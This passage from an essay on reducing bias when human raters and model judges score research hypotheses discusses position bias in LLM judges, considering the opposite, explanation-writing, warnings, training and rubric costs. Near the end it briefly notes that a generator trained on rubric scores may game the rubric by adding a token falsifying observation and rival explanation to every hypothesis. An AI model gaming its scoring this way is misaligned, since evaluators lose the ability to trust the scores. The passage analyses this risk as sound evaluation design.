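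Model judges still have some problems when given anchored descriptions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) gave six models a description for each score from 1 to 5 and found that they still favoured some positions in the list. Shuffling the order and averaging the results should reduce this bias. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that small changes in a rubric's wording can alter verdicts, and that irrelevant criteria made judging worse in coding tasks. A rubric with five relevant questions may therefore work better than one with fifteen.

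### Making the case against a hypothesis

The question about the best rival is one of several remedies that make the evaluator do some work. The best known is *considering the opposite*, or thinking about how one's current belief could be wrong. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested it in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, it corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

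One likely reason is that considering the opposite gives people something specific to do. Someone trying to be fair may feel they already are. A rater who believes the sleep hypothesis could instead ask, "Would I trust this study as much if it had found no link between sleep and errors?" An economist who doubts the hypothesis should ask the reverse.

The technique can also reduce *anchoring*, the influence of a number on later estimates, in experts. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported that experts were less influenced by a suggested value if they first listed arguments against it. Raters who see a model judge's score before giving their own could list arguments against that score, though hiding it would be simpler.

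An alternative can help even if it isn't the exact opposite. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining a second possible outcome reduced the extra confidence that comes from explaining only one, provided the second outcome was plausible. For the nurses, "understaffing causes the errors" would therefore be a more useful alternative than a far-fetched explanation.

These experiments measured bias, not the ability to pick out true hypotheses. Looking for objections might lower the ratings of good and bad hypotheses equally, as strict instructions did in the soundness tests of model judges. To find out, a laboratory would have to try the technique on hypotheses whose test results it already knows.

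### Writing out the mechanism

People usually rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain how it works. Raters who try to write out a hypothesis's mechanism also seem likely to become less sure that the hypothesis is true.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, found a similar effect for political opinions. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, such as a flat tax, and had each person explain step by step how two of them work. People's average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among those who also gave their opinions beforehand, the average distance from the neutral midpoint fell from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their opinions instead of explaining the policies didn't become more moderate.

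Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and then 405 people, and a third experiment, about donations, with 343. People again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their opinions were just as extreme as before. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists another failed replication by Walker and colleagues from 2023.

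These failures undermine the claim that exposing gaps in people's understanding moderates their opinions, although Crawford and Ruscio confirmed that explaining exposes the gaps. Political opinions also depend on values, so explaining might have a different effect on a rating of whether broken sleep reduces working memory. It could lower the rating or raise it, because imagining how an outcome might come about tends to make it seem more likely.

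A laboratory should therefore not count on explanation-writing to lower inflated ratings, but it is still useful for revealing missing steps. If a rater can't explain how reduced working memory leads to a wrong dose, a second reader can see the gap, however either of them feels about the hypothesis. Raters should be asked to explain how each step causes the next, and never why the hypothesis is right. Crawford and Ruscio also found that people who justify a belief they already hold tend to believe it more strongly.

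### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add, but general ones did little to weaken the effect of repetition on people or of style on model judges. A specific label describing each text's style helped the model judges more. For human raters, a warning such as "This text mentions a brain region, so check whether the region explains anything" will probably help more than "Beware of bias."

The evidence on training is mixed. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge reported that graduate students who played a short training game about confirmation bias were later less likely to choose a poor solution that fitted their first theory of a business case. Nothing in the case reminded them of the training. But a 2004 randomized trial by Sara Schroter and colleagues found that short training courses only slightly improved the work of a medical journal's reviewers.

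Nobody tested whether the students in Väth and colleagues' classroom exercise later became better judges. Feedback may matter more than instruction. A laboratory could train raters on items with known answers, as Unkelbach's experiment did. The raters would fill in the rubric for old hypotheses and then learn what the experiments found.

### What structure costs

The most obvious drawback is time. Four raters who each spend 3 minutes on each of 500 hypotheses need 100 hours in total, and at 15 minutes per hypothesis they need 500 hours. A laboratory could use the full rubric only for hypotheses that pass a quick first round, but style has the most influence on quick overall impressions. In a safer first round, raters would answer one factual question, such as whether the hypothesis makes a prediction that could turn out false.

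Rubrics can also give a false sense of precision. The estimate of 0.27 for the nurse hypothesis was the product of three guesses. If each guess could be off by 0.1, the estimate could be from 0.16 to 0.42. Repeating the scoring doesn't remove this uncertainty. In Sunkavalli's study, most models gave nearly the same score each time, but on three of four sets of English essays, a second trained rater came closer to the first rater's scores than the best model did.

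Multiplying the probabilities of the links can also favour vague hypotheses. "Sleep problems cause the errors" has fewer stated links than the version with working memory, so it gets a higher product. The vaguer claim is more probable, but a laboratory that selects on this number alone will collect claims that are hard to test. The separate score for whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing should correct for this.

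A generator trained on rubric scores may learn to satisfy the rubric by adding a falsifying observation and a named rival explanation to every hypothesis. Those items would then no longer help to distinguish good hypotheses from bad ones. Raters should therefore find the rival explanation and the outside evidence themselves instead of copying them from the text.

A rubric may underrate unconventional ideas the most. In the early 1980s, the idea that bacteria cause ulcers would have scored badly on the questions about rivals, outside evidence and past success, although it was worth pursuing. Some questions won't apply to a hypothesis, for instance when nobody has tested anything comparable. Raters should be able to answer "does not apply" without lowering the score, and to nominate a low-scoring hypothesis for a second look if they give a reason. The laboratory can also test a few randomly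 chosen rejects to estimate how many good hypotheses the rubric misses.
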